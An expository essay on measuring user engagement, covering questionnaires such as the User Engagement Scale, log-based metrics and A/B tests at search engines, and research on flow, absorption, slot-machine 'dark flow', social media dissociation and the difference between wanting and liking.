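Most of the usability statements describe problems, so agreeing with them indicates poor usability. Researchers reverse the answers to these statements before averaging, by subtracting each from 6. If someone gives 2 to "frustrated", 1 to "confusing" and 3 to "taxing", the reversed answers are 4, 5 and 3, and the usability score is their average, 4. Without the reversal, the score would be 2, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the system was hard to use. In the long form, seven of the eight usability statements need reversing, as does the statement about the experience not going as planned.

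Mixing the wording in this way lowers the correlation between attention and usability, because a person who agrees with everything out of politeness gets 5 for attention and 1 for usability on the short form. This may partly explain why the correlation was only 0.18 and 0.25 in the shopping surveys, and −0.03 among the 91 British students who read online news in O'Brien and Cairns's study.

After reversal, each subscale score is the mean of its statements. Now take two people who have used the same video app:

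| | Attention | Usability | Aesthetics | Reward | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Second user | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 |

The first user lost track of time and thought the visit was hardly worth it. The second was partly watching the stove, but found the right video and was very pleased. Their experiences were opposite in the two respects that matter most here, but their overall scores are identical. (The long form's instructions add the four subscale means without dividing, so both users would get 15 out of 20.) A designer could raise the overall score by making either experience more common.

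The news study is a milder, real example of how an average can hide differences between the subscales. O'Brien and Cairns had some students browse the BBC's site and others the *International Herald Tribune*'s, which they knew much less well. The BBC scored higher for aesthetics (3.7 against 2.7) and usability (4.4 against 4.1), but the two sites scored about the same for attention (2.7 and 2.8) and endurability (3.7 and 3.6). Averaging all the scores would put the BBC ahead without showing that its readers were no more absorbed and found the visit no more worthwhile.

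The scale has no official threshold for a high score. O'Brien and colleagues let each researcher decide what level is adequate, so a score of 3.75 is useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same study.

### How far to trust the scores

Many studies use only a few statements or a single subscale and still report the result as engagement. O'Brien and colleagues accept the use of single subscales but warn that a study using only focused attention has measured only one component of engagement. Using part of the scale also makes it hard to interpret a finding of no difference between two systems, because the scale may be insensitive or the researchers may have left out the statements that would have shown a difference.

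Another weakness is that the answers depend on memory. The bookseller's customers were rating purchases they had made up to three months earlier. If they remembered them the way people remembered the cold-water trials, we can learn little from their answers about most of the time they spent shopping.

Some statements also make less sense outside shopping. The one about the experience not going as planned fitted badly in both the news and the book-search data, probably because participants in an experiment have no plans. Willingness to recommend the book-search system was only weakly related to the rest of the reward subscale, perhaps because friends and family could not have used it. In a study by Warnock and Lalmas, the aesthetics statements did not distinguish an attractive version of a website from a deliberately ugly one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the American participants'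 unfamiliarity with one of the sites, the BBC's, may explain this, but their explanation came after the fact, and the failure is serious for a subscale about looks.

The UES agrees fairly well with other questionnaires. Focused attention correlates with measures of flow and cognitive absorption, and perceived usability correlates with other usability scales. Comparisons with physiology and behaviour have given mixed results, partly because bodily arousal and a long time on a task can come from frustration as easily as from interest. In the study of gamers, the UES and a flow scale together explained only 11% of the variation in how far players got.

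UES scores can be a poor guide to how well a system serves its purpose. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 medical students to practise interviewing an AI patient with an AI tutor's help, or to work through the same cases in a structured format without a language model. In a final interview, the AI group scored 71.8% on average and the other group 55.6%. On the UES, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the AI group scored 69.8 and the other group 66.9. Only about 58% of students completed the UES, and Yang and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, so it cannot show that the two experiences were equally engaging. The AI group had also practised in the format of the exam, which may account for some of its lead. Even so, the UES scores alone would have given no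 reason to expect such a gap in performance.

### Can logs predict the scores?

If logs could predict UES scores, companies would not need to interrupt users with a questionnaire. Zhuang, Toms and Demartini (2016), in *The Relationship between User Perception and User Behaviour*, compared the two for 157 people who browsed an online image collection until they were bored. They reduced 13 logged behaviours to three factors: searching, browsing, and a general factor that covered total time and saving items. The general factor correlated with focused attention at 0.35, explaining about 12% of the variance. The instruction to continue until bored probably strengthened this correlation, since it made time depend on how long people stayed interested. None of the three factors was clearly related to aesthetics or usability.

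Zhuang, Demartini and Toms (2017), in *Understanding Engagement through Search Behaviour*, then studied 377 people who carried out assigned search tasks in a laboratory. They tried to predict each person's scores on four of the original subscales (usability, felt involvement, endurability and novelty, but not focused attention) from 37 features of the logs, such as the number of queries and the time spent on pages. They concluded that prediction is possible, and that features related to time and queries work best.

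In *Understanding and Predicting User Perception of Engagement through User Behaviour* (Zhuang, 2019), models predicted scores on the scale with limited accuracy, using 34 features from 377 searchers. The models predicted whether each person's score was in the upper or lower group, split at the median. The best model was right 63.4% of the time for endurability, where always guessing the larger group gets about 50%, and 63.7% of the time for usability, where guessing gets 56.5%. The gains for novelty (63.9% against 58.1%) and felt involvement (54.1% against 52.0%) were small enough to be due to chance. One type of model did slightly worse than guessing on both novelty and felt involvement when it used all 34 features instead of a selected few.

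The thesis also analyses the 157 people who browsed images, and the same behaviour meant different things in the two groups. Time on the task correlated with novelty at 0.34 and with felt involvement at 0.35 among the browsers, but at only 0.07 and 0.04 among the searchers. Searchers who issued more queries or spent longer on results pages tended to rate the system as less usable (correlations of −0.24 and −0.25), presumably because they were struggling to find things. *An Empirical Study of Interest, Task Complexity, and Search Behaviour* likewise found that people who explored more results pages were less engaged, while people who bookmarked pages were more engaged. A program trained on the browsers to treat extra time as involvement would give its highest scores to some of the searchers who were having the most trouble.

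## What do behavioural engagement metrics count?

Most services judge engagement from their logs alone, without questionnaires. A log can yield dozens of metrics, which often give conflicting results for the same users. Lehmann, Lalmas and colleagues argued in *Models of User Engagement* (2012) that no fixed set of metrics suits every service. They used eight common metrics, divided into three groups.

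| Group | Metric | What it counts over a period, such as a month |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Users | Different people who visit the site |
| Popularity | Visits | Visits by all of those people together |
| Popularity | Clicks | Pages they open, over all visits |
| Activity | Pages per visit | Average number of pages opened in one visit |
| Activity | Time per visit | Average length of one visit |
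| Loyalty | Active days | Days on which a person visits at least once |
| Loyalty | Return rate | Visits per person |
| Loyalty | Total time | Time a person spends on the site, over all visits |

The names of the groups suggest more than the metrics measure. Loyalty normally means staying with something when you could leave, but the loyalty metrics only count how much a person used the service. An employee who has to log in to a timesheet system every morning scores very well on active days. The same name can also refer to different calculations. In one music study that *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* describes, loyalty was the fraction of users who came back at all.

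The groups overlap, too, because

$$\text{total time per person} = \text{visits per person} \times \text{average time per visit}.$$

Total time is a loyalty metric, but a site can raise it without a single extra visit, just by making each visit longer.

In their 2014 book, Lalmas and colleagues divide metrics by scale. Within-session metrics cover a single interaction, such as a click and the seconds spent on the page it opens, or a whole session, including its length and the number of pages viewed. Between-session metrics, such as active days or the time until the next visit, describe what a person does over weeks or months. A company can read within-session metrics the same day but has to wait for between-session ones. Further data can change how a metric is interpreted. A click may look like a success even though the person left the page after three seconds, and a short session may look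 like a failure even if they have come back every day since.

All of this depends on where the analyst ends a session. Search companies commonly end one after 30 minutes without activity. If you search for a hotel, phone your sister for 40 minutes and then search again, that counts as two visits, but with a 20-minute call it would count as one long visit. Measured time also includes time people spend doing other things. In *From site to inter-site user engagement*, Lehmann (2015) found that people multitask within online sessions, which changes what we can infer from time on a site.

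### Two users, one log

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same website for a week. Ana visits once, on Saturday, for two hours and opens 40 pages. Ben visits for five minutes on each of six days and opens four pages each time.

| Metric | Ana | Ben | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, and so return rate | 1 | 6 | Ben |
| Clicks | 40 | 24 | Ana |
| Pages per visit | 40 | 4 | Ana |
| Time per visit | 120 minutes | 5 minutes | Ana |
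| Active days | 1 | 6 | Ben |
| Total time | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | Ana |

Ben is more engaged by three of the metrics (counting visits and return rate separately), and Ana by four. Even metrics in the same group disagree. Ben has more active days but Ana has more total time, and both are supposed to measure loyalty.

Average session length also depends on how it is calculated. The site's seven visits lasted 150 minutes altogether, so the average visit was about 21 minutes long. But if an analyst first works out each person's average and then averages those, the answer is (120 + 5) / 2 = 62.5 minutes, about three times as long. Both methods are reasonable. The average can also fall when someone uses the site more. If Ana likes the site enough to return on Sunday for five minutes, her return rate doubles and her total time goes up, but her average time per visit falls from 120 minutes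 to 62.5. A team that had promised to raise average session length would have to report a decline because of her second visit.

### Why services succeed with different profiles

Whether Ana's or Ben's pattern of use is better depends on what the site is for. If it is a game, Ana's Saturday looks like a success, since people usually play for the sake of playing. For a news site, Ben's habit of checking the headlines for five minutes every morning is probably better. People go to a search engine to find something and leave, so a good one would produce short visits like Ben's, and Ana's two hours are a worrying sign.

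Most people need a tax service once a year, so one active day out of 365 is healthy. Ana may have filed her whole return in two hours. If so, the service worked, but a better one would have let her finish in 40 minutes. If Ben is also filing a return, his six short visits suggest that he keeps getting stuck or has to look for documents. Improving the service would lower almost every metric in the table except the number of users.

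Lehmann and colleagues looked for such differences in the logs of a range of sites. They used a clustering algorithm to group sites with similar metric values. They did this with the metrics for all users, then with separate metrics for occasional and frequent visitors, and then with separate metrics for weekdays and weekends. The separate metrics can show differences that a monthly average hides. For example, two sites may have the same average number of active days, even though one has a few daily visitors and many who come only once, while everybody visits the other about once a week.

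They found several distinct patterns rather than one scale from unengaging to engaging. Popularity, activity and loyalty varied largely independently from site to site, so a site's number of visitors was a poor guide to how long they stayed or how often they returned. Lehmann's later work suggests some reasons for this. Engagement depended on the quality of a site's content, how its pages linked to one another, and the users' own interests, which the site doesn't control.

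Within a single service, however, the music study mentioned above compared several ways of recommending songs and found signs that how often listeners accepted recommendations, how active they were and whether they returned were related. Results across services can differ from this because people use search engines and games for different purposes, and that difference outweighs all others, whereas two versions of one music service serve the same purpose. It is therefore much safer to compare a service with another version of itself than with a different service.

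The clusters can help keep a search team from copying a games company's targets, but they don't help in deciding whether a site is good. A site's profile shows only which other sites people use in a similar way, and an excellent search engine and a dull game may both have short visits. Lehmann and colleagues present the work as a first step.

### When worse search results raised the numbers

Even two versions of the same service can be hard to compare. In an online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version while the rest keep the old one, then compares the two groups. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes such an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Yet that group's distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and its revenue per user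 rose by more than 30%.

Both increases occur because the main results are bad. People have to rephrase their queries and try again, and they click more on the advertisements, which look better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to a competitor.

This was awkward because two of Bing's main long-term goals were its revenue per search and its query share, meaning its percentage of the distinct queries that people made on all search engines in a month. Judged by those goals, the team should have kept the bug. To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries on Bing into three parts:

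$$\frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The total number of queries is the number of users × sessions per user × queries per session. A rise in any of these can raise the total, but each means something different. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.2 and annoys people enough to cut their sessions to 9.5. The total rises 4.5%, to 1,000 × 9.5 × 2.2 = 20,900, although people are coming less often and working harder each time.

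The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session should fall if people are finding things faster, but it also falls when they give up, so Kohavi and colleagues would minimise it only if people still completed their tasks. They instead made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments, on the grounds that satisfied users will visit more often. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, since one session can contain several tasks and one task can stretch over several sessions, but they had no good way to tell from a log where a task begins and ends.

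They kept revenue as a measure but advised trying to raise it without lowering sessions per user, which would rule out gains like the one from the bug. They also pointed to the same mistake in advertising. A search engine that buys ads to attract new users might naturally pay most for those that lead to sessions with many queries, and so spend its money bringing people to pages where they get frustrated.

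### Does coming back show satisfaction?

Sessions per user is a better choice than queries per user, but it depends on the assumption that people come back because they were satisfied. Researchers can test part of this assumption by deliberately making a service worse. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) did this at a large commercial search engine in early 2011 and reported it in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days, about half of 2.2 million users got results from an older, less accurate ranking program. For the query "yahoo email", for example, the current program put the email page first, while the old one put Yahoo's home page first, followed by two fairly irrelevant pages.

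Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day, but fewer queries succeeded. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. This is a guess based on behaviour, and nobody asked the searchers whether they were satisfied. Sessions per user, the company's preferred metric for identifying the better program, rose for the first three days and then declined. The difference between the groups became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. If the company had stopped the experiment after three days, even this metric would have favoured the worse program.

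Across all users, people with the worse results were eventually active on only 0.3% fewer days, and there was no sign that more of them left for good. One reason the effect was so small is that many had hardly noticed the change, since the first three results were often the same under both programs. Song and colleagues therefore picked out roughly 5,000 people in each group who had searched for at least one of about 450 badly affected queries, but only after the third week. Until then the two groups behaved alike. Afterwards, sessions per user among those with the worse results dropped by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the lowest point.

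These people also changed what they searched for. They made more queries than the other group for about a week, then fewer. A growing share of their remaining queries were easy ones from people who already knew which site they wanted, such as "facebook". As that share grew, the proportion of queries that led to a click recovered to about the same level as in the other group. People had stopped bringing their difficult questions, but somebody who looked only at clicks in the final weeks might have concluded that the problem was over.

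This is good evidence that return visits respond to quality. Because Song and colleagues assigned people at random and changed only the ranking, the worse results must have caused the drop. But the experiment compared two groups, so it doesn't show that a person who visits every day is more satisfied than one who visits weekly, or that a service with many return visits has satisfied users. The relationship was rough even within the experiment, where people who had met more than two of the bad queries did not have significantly fewer sessions than people who had met one or two.

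A related metric is absence time, the time between one session and the next. Dupret and Lalmas proposed it as a measure of satisfaction in *Absence time and user engagement* (2013), reasoning that satisfied users come back sooner, and tried it on Yahoo's question-and-answer site. Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues then applied it to 21 search engine experiments in *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*. Experts had already judged the change in each experiment by studying many other metrics, and absence time agreed with them in 14 of the 21. This is some evidence for the metric, but if every verdict was either "better" or "worse", tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

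Chakraborty and colleagues also found that people tended to return sooner after sessions with more queries and clicks. Given the Bing bug, this finding calls for caution, because some of those people may have failed to find the answer and returned to try again. Quick returns to a game are ambiguous for a different reason. *From Theory to Behaviour* (2020) suggests that players who rarely quit and are never away for long find the game especially salient, meaning that it has a strong motivational pull on them, but that could also be true of people who check it compulsively.

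People may also come back for several reasons other than satisfaction. Ben's six visits might be a habit. He opens the site whenever he is waiting for the kettle to boil, and would open something else if its icon were in the same place. Song and colleagues found that people who got worse search results used the search engine less but did not leave. This is consistent with a good deal of habit, and equally consistent with a sensible judgement that the search engine was still fine for finding Facebook. To separate habit from judgement, a researcher could move the icon and see whether Ben looks for it.

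Lock-in works differently, because the person may know they want to leave. Someone who has used the same email address for 15 years would have to tell their bank, their doctor and everyone they know about a new one. Leaving gets harder with use, so the people who look most loyal in the log can be the least free to leave. Search has little lock-in, since another search engine is a few seconds away, which is probably one reason bad results reduced visits at all. The same experiment on an email service might find no drop in visits even if users were furious.

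Some services have no real competitor. Return visits to a tax office's website, for example, show only that people owe tax. Where people do have a choice, a stricter definition of loyalty helps. In *Loyalty in Online Communities*, Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied discussion groups on Reddit and counted people as loyal to a group only if they consistently preferred it to all the others. A person who visits ten groups every day would have a high return rate in each but would not be loyal to any. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of loyalty, though someone can consistently prefer the least bad of several poor options.

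Hamilton and colleagues also found that people's first interactions with a group predicted how likely they were to become loyal, which suggests to them that some users are loyal by nature. If so, a service can have a high return rate partly because of the kind of people who join it. A randomized experiment deals with this problem, since both groups will contain about as many naturally loyal people. It also deals with existing habits and lock-in, as long as the change under test doesn't affect them.

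Notifications are harder to deal with, because they are often what a company is testing. Suppose a service sends a daily reminder to a random half of its users, and their visits rise from three a week to four. The reminder caused the extra visit, but the service is no better than before, and some people may have opened it only to clear the notification. Judged by sessions per user, the reminder would still be a success, just as better search results would be. The company could count only the visits that people make without a prompt, or it could stop the reminders after a month and see whether visits fall back to three a week. If they do, the extra visit probably depended on the reminder. If they don't, people may have discovered that they like the service or may just have formed a habit, and the log will look the same either way. An endurability question, about whether the visits were worthwhile,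 would be a better way to find out.

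## Does absorbed attention show that an experience is good?

People often lose track of time when they enjoy something, so a long, unbroken session might suggest that the person had a good time. Flow, cognitive absorption and immersion are three ideas about deep attention that seem to support this inference, but they differ on whether the attention has to be pleasant.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea of flow from examples of people who were absorbed in an activity and seemed to enjoy it intensely. In *Flow* (1990), he defined it as being "so involved in an activity that nothing else seems to matter". It usually requires a clear goal, prompt feedback, and a challenge that matches the person's skill. A rock climber, for example, is trying to reach the top and can tell at once whether a foothold is secure, but will get bored on a route that is too easy or anxious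 on one that is too hard. During flow, people concentrate intensely, feel in control, stop being self-conscious, misjudge how much time has passed, and find the activity worth doing for its own sake.

Researchers who applied the idea of flow to computers disagreed about which of these things cause flow, which are part of it and which result from it. Agarwal and Karahanna (2000) review several versions in *Time Flies When You're Having Fun*. Ghani and Deshpande make concentration and enjoyment the two key characteristics of flow, so by their definition nobody can be in flow without enjoying it. Hoffman and Novak instead treat a positive experience as a result of flow, so researchers can test whether flow leads to one.

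A video feed meets few of the conditions. The tap owner started with a goal, but watching the funny videos had no goal and took no skill. The owner could watch them for an hour and have little in common with the climber except concentrating and losing track of time.

### Absorption in software

Agarwal and Karahanna drew on the concept of flow to define cognitive absorption, "a state of deep involvement with software", which has five dimensions. The last column of the table gives each dimension's loading, which measures how closely it follows a person's overall absorption.

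| Dimension | One of its statements | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dissociation | "Time flies when I am using the Web" | 0.70 |
| Focused immersion | "While using the Web, I am absorbed in what I am doing" | 0.74 |
| Heightened enjoyment | "I have fun interacting with the Web" | 0.87 |
| Control | "When using the Web I feel in control" | 0.64 |
| Curiosity | "Using the Web excites my curiosity" | 0.83 |

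They surveyed 288 business students, with an average age of 23, in a compulsory statistics course. Students who were more absorbed in the Web also found it easier to use and more useful. Beliefs about ease of use and usefulness are central to the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people adopt software. Students' confidence with software explained 13.5% of the variation in ease-of-use ratings, and adding absorption raised this to 46%. Absorption also explained 17% of the variation in usefulness ratings beyond what confidence and ease of use explained, bringing that total to about 46% as well.

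Agarwal and Karahanna's explanation for this is that people who spend a lot of time enjoying themselves feel a need to justify it, and so conclude that what they are doing must be useful. If that is right, a high usefulness rating is partly a rationalization, and is poor evidence that absorbed people get more done. The survey can't show whether the explanation is right, because the students answered every question in one sitting. Later researchers repeated the study with social media (Tourinho and de Oliveira (2019), *Time flies when you are having fun*) and with ChatGPT (Almeida Lima, Bellei and colleagues (2024), *Time Flies When You Are Having Fun*). Both studies broadly supported the original model. But they followed the same procedures, so their results show that the pattern is stable without explaining it.

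Two of the five statements about time concern staying on the Web for longer than planned. The tap owner would agree with both, so something they regret would raise their absorption score. Feeling in control also raises the score, although people who keep overstaying may well not feel in control. This might be one reason why control has the lowest loading. Agarwal and Karahanna suggest two other reasons, that one of the control statements worked badly and that control may not matter much on the Web.

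### Immersion in games

Players are immersed when a game engages them so much that they stop noticing their surroundings and feel as if they are in the game. In *Measuring and Defining the Experience of Immersion in Games* (2008), Jennett, Cox and colleagues introduced a 31-item questionnaire on cognitive involvement, emotional involvement, dissociation from the real world, challenge and control. It became the most widely used measure of immersion, although it was based on only 244 responses, fewer than 6% of them from women.

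Cutting, Aung and colleagues re-examined the original questionnaire in *The development and validation of the Immersion Experience Questionnaire Short Form (IEQ-SF)*, using 3,539 responses about 669 games. In the half of the data they used to explore its structure, reliability was only 0.23 for the challenge items and 0.37 for the control items, far below the usual minimum of 0.7. Three factors described the answers better than five. The short form has four statements on involvement, four on dissociation from the real world and three on challenge.

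Cutting and colleagues had 164 people play one of two versions of a puzzle game for five minutes. In the normal version, players joined dots of the same colour within a limited number of moves. In the dull version, all the dots were the same colour and there was no limit. The normal version scored 3.46 for immersion and the dull one 2.82. The gap was largest for challenge (3.14 against 2.22) and smallest for dissociation (3.07 against 2.70). Difficulty counts towards the immersion score, so part of the difference came from one game being harder. A player who is completely absorbed in an effortless game cannot get the maximum score.

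The 11 statements also include "I enjoyed playing the game". Cutting and colleagues left out a statement about wanting to play again, partly because they thought it was close in meaning to enjoyment. Research on wanting and liking gives reason to doubt that the two are so close.

| | Is enjoyment part of it? | Does it require challenge? | Can it be unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | In some versions; in others it is a result | Yes, matched to skill | Not usually while it lasts, though it may have bad consequences |
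| Cognitive absorption | Yes, one dimension of five | No | Only at the cost of a much lower score |
| Immersion | Not in the definition, but one statement of 11 in the short form | Not in the definition, but three statements of 11 | Yes; feeling in suspense about doing well even raises the score |

### How much of the link is true by definition?

If a scale includes enjoyment, its scores will correlate with enjoyment whether or not absorbed people enjoy themselves. Suppose a researcher puts the five dimensions of cognitive absorption on a standard scale and averages them:

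$$A = \frac{T + F + E + C + Q}{5},$$

where $E$ is enjoyment and the other letters stand for lost time, focus, control and curiosity. Suppose also that none of the five has anything to do with the others. The correlation between absorption and enjoyment is then

$$\frac{1/5}{\sqrt{1/5}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45.$$

The researcher could report that absorbed users are more satisfied, even though losing track of time was unrelated to how much people enjoyed themselves.

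In real data the dimensions are related, which raises the correlation. In Agarwal and Karahanna's study, overall absorption shared about 76% of its variation with enjoyment but only 49% with losing track of time (these figures are the squared loadings). Their measure of absorption is therefore closer to a measure of enjoyment than of losing track of time.

The short immersion scale has much less of this problem. Someone who was gripped and miserable might score 5 on ten of the statements and 1 on the one about enjoyment, for an average of 51/11, or about 4.6 out of 5. The scale is therefore better suited to studying unhappy absorption, but a reader could take the 4.6 as a sign that the game was very good. A clearer method is to score attention by itself, as the focused-attention subscale of the UES does, and compare that score with a separate measure of pleasure.

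### Pleasure and harm at the slot machine

Research on gambling has compared absorption with enjoyment. In *Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling*, Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) had 129 frequent players make 301 spins on a realistic simulator in the lobby of a Canadian casino. The players then rated five statements about flow, such as "I forgot everything around me" and "I lost track of time". None of the five statements was about enjoyment, which the players rated separately.

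Flow and enjoyment still correlated at 0.63, so each explains about 40% of the variation in the other. This is better evidence that absorption is pleasant than a flow scale that included enjoyment could provide. But both sets of ratings came from the same questionnaire after the same session, which probably inflates the correlation.

But players who reported more flow also tended to have more gambling problems (a correlation of 0.25) and more symptoms of depression (0.29). Enjoyment was not clearly related to either. Dixon and colleagues call this "dark flow", meaning a pleasurable state that does harm. They contrast it with the excitement of winning, which they measured by how much harder players pressed the spin button after bigger wins. Players who reacted more strongly to wins enjoyed the session somewhat more (0.24) but did not have more gambling problems.

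An earlier experiment, which Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) describe in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, shows how the design of a machine can contribute. The analysis covered 136 regular gamblers who played 250 spins on each of two games. In one they bet 20 cents on a single line of symbols, and in the other they bet one cent on each of 20 lines. Both games paid back 92.4% of the money that players staked, but they did so differently:

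| Result of a spin | Single line | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 237 | 168 |
| Less than the bet back | 0 | 49 |
| 20 to 80 cents back | 2 | 21 |
| A dollar or more back | 11 | 12 |

The 49 spins in the second row are "losses disguised as wins". A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back loses five cents, but the machine plays music and animations much as it does for a win. People pressed the button about as hard after these losses as after small wins. They also enjoyed the 20-line game more, and 76% preferred it.

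On the 20-line game, flow correlated with gambling problems at 0.57, while enjoyment correlated with them at only 0.09. Asking players whether they had lost track of time would therefore be a better way to find those most at risk than asking whether they were having fun. On the single-line game, the correlation between flow and gambling problems was significantly lower, at 0.49.

Losing track of time at a slot machine is expensive. With these odds, each 20-cent spin costs a player about 1.5 cents on average, so ten spins a minute cost roughly $9 an hour. Players also get into this state without a balance of challenge and skill, which is one of the usual conditions for flow. The machine gives prompt feedback and the goal is clear enough, but skill doesn't affect the result. Either flow doesn't need that balance, or these questionnaires measure only the attention part of flow.

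Dixon and colleagues suspect that some depressed players enjoy flow because it stops them from dwelling on their problems. In the earlier experiment, depression correlated with flow at 0.51, and players who reported more flow also expected more strongly that gambling would cheer them up and relieve tension. The explanation is plausible, but the studies don't establish causation, and gambling losses could just as well make people depressed.

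*Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks* (2017) tested people's attention instead of relying entirely on their own reports of it. People played a slot machine while watching for targets at the edge of their vision. Among experienced players, those with more gambling problems were worse at detecting the targets. Their attention does seem to have been narrower, so the correlations are probably not just due to how problem gamblers fill in questionnaires.

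### Scrolling without taking anything in

Slot-machine players pay attention to the machine, but people who scroll through social media may not be paying attention to the content at all. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read*, Baughan, Zhang and colleagues study this as normative dissociation, an everyday state in which attention narrows so much that people lose awareness of themselves, of time and of their ability to choose. A reader in this state may be absorbed in the book, or in a daydream while their eyes move down the page. In both cases, people usually notice only afterwards that they were absorbed.

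Baughan and colleagues built a Twitter app called Chirp, and 43 people in the United States used it for four weeks. Each person spent a week with each of four versions:

- a plain version;
- one that let people sort accounts into lists and marked where they had already read;
- one that showed usage statistics and a time-limit message, which asked every 20 minutes whether they wanted to continue;
- one with all of these features.

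The University of Washington's *People enter a dissociative state when using social media* (2022) describes a study in which an app, Chirp, asked people about dissociation while they were using it. The researchers interviewed 11 of them at the end. Some described their absorption as a welcome break. Others had slipped into it without meaning to, took in nothing and felt they had wasted their time. Features added to the app significantly reduced dissociation. Participants generally liked these changes, and one said that Chirp felt safer with them.

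Even steady scrolling is therefore weak evidence of attention, since the person may be thinking about an argument with their sister. Dissociation also makes questionnaires less reliable, because people remember less of what happens during it and have less to base a rating on. Asking people during use avoids the memory problem, but the question itself may interrupt the dissociation.

### What the body shows

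Physiological measures don't depend on memory. In *The psychophysiology of Instagram*, Wadsley and Ihssen recorded the heart rate and skin conductance (which rises with sweating) of 54 students who used Instagram every day. The students read a news article, used Instagram on their own phones and then read another article, for 15 minutes each. During the second article, the researchers sent four Instagram messages to the students' phones, which the students were not allowed to touch.

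| | First article | Instagram | Second article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 77.5 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 10.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 |

The heart often slows when people pay close attention to something new or emotionally important, while sweating indicates arousal. Wadsley and Ihssen take the combination to mean that the students were deeply absorbed and excited by a reward. They attribute the further rise in skin conductance after Instagram to stress, partly because the students reported more stress, anxiety and craving for social media at the end than after the first article. None of the physiological changes was related to how problematic the students' usual social media use was.

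The evidence that the students were absorbed in Instagram is reasonable, but the evidence that they enjoyed it is weak, because nobody asked them. Skin conductance can't show whether they did, because it rose while they used Instagram and rose again afterwards. Wadsley and Ihssen interpret the first rise as pleasant excitement and the second as distress, based on earlier research and the ratings.

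The evidence about stopping has weaknesses too. The students gave ratings only after the first article and after the second, so the extra stress could have come from Instagram itself, from having to stop, or from hearing messages arrive that they could not read. Every student also went through the phases in the same order. The pattern was the same without the first five minutes of each phase, so the switch between tasks is unlikely to explain the results, but skin conductance could still have drifted upwards over the session. A comparison group that read articles for all 45 minutes would help test for this.

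### In defence of losing yourself

The best argument for absorption is that people seek it out on purpose and often feel better for it. Baughan and colleagues cite research in which films, books and games reduced stress and improved mood, and in which people played phone games they considered mindless in order to recover from unpleasant situations. Suppose a nurse comes home after a bad shift, decides to watch an hour of silly videos and goes to bed in a better mood. The hour served its purpose, which was to stop thinking about work, even if the nurse can't remember any of the videos the next day.

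I think this defence is right about the nurse, and it shows that mindless use isn't always wasted time. But Dixon and colleagues believe the same relief from unpleasant thoughts attracts depressed gamblers, and it may be just as real for them. The cases differ in whether the person meant to spend the time this way and in what they lost by it, neither of which is part of absorption.

### Telling flow from capture in a log

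A log can sometimes show whether the conditions for flow were present. A chess website records how strong each opponent was, who won and how many mistakes each player made. If someone keeps choosing slightly stronger opponents and gets better over several months, their challenges match their skills, and flow is a plausible explanation for their long sessions. Slot machines and most feeds involve no skill to improve, so their logs can't contain similar evidence.

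Even the chess player's log doesn't prove that the experience is good, because the same person may start one more game at three in the morning when they can't bear to stop after a loss. Csikszentmihalyi himself warned, in a passage that Dixon and colleagues quote, that a person who seeks flow can become "captive of a certain kind of order" and unwilling to deal with the rest of life.

An experiment can show more than a log of ordinary use. A service could give a random half of its users a message like Chirp's, asking every 20 minutes whether they want to continue. If these users have much shorter sessions than the others, some of the usual viewing time comes from people who would have stopped if they had thought about it. If they carry on, the result is harder to interpret, because a compulsive gambler would press "continue" and so would someone enjoying a good film.

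Baughan and colleagues distinguish flow from the "zone" that gamblers describe mainly by how people judge the experience afterwards. People feel affirmed after flow and depleted after the zone. Logs of clicks and viewing time don't record that judgement. Platforms could at least show a message asking users what the last few posts were about. Users who have no idea probably weren't paying attention, however long the posts were on the screen. But remembering the posts well shows only that users were paying attention, and they may still wish they had stopped an hour earlier.

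## Can people want to use something they do not enjoy?

People can also want to open an app without expecting to enjoy it. Someone sees a red number on an app's icon, feels a strong urge to open the app, and finds nothing they enjoy, just as they expected. An hour later, another red number has the same effect. If this happens often, the number of times a person opens an app is poor evidence that they enjoy it.

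The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge propose that people could want something they do not enjoy because wanting and liking are different. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. Wanting is the motivational pull of the reward and of anything that signals it, such as the smell of food. They call this pull incentive salience, and it differs from ordinary wanting, which involves beliefs about what would be good. A smoker who has sincerely decided to quit can still feel drawn to a cigarette. People can feel this pull even towards something they correctly remember as disappointing.

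### What dopamine changes

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought it produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge thought so too at first, as they recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). To test the idea, researchers measured pleasure by facial reactions to tastes, because an animal's choices might reflect wanting instead. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly.

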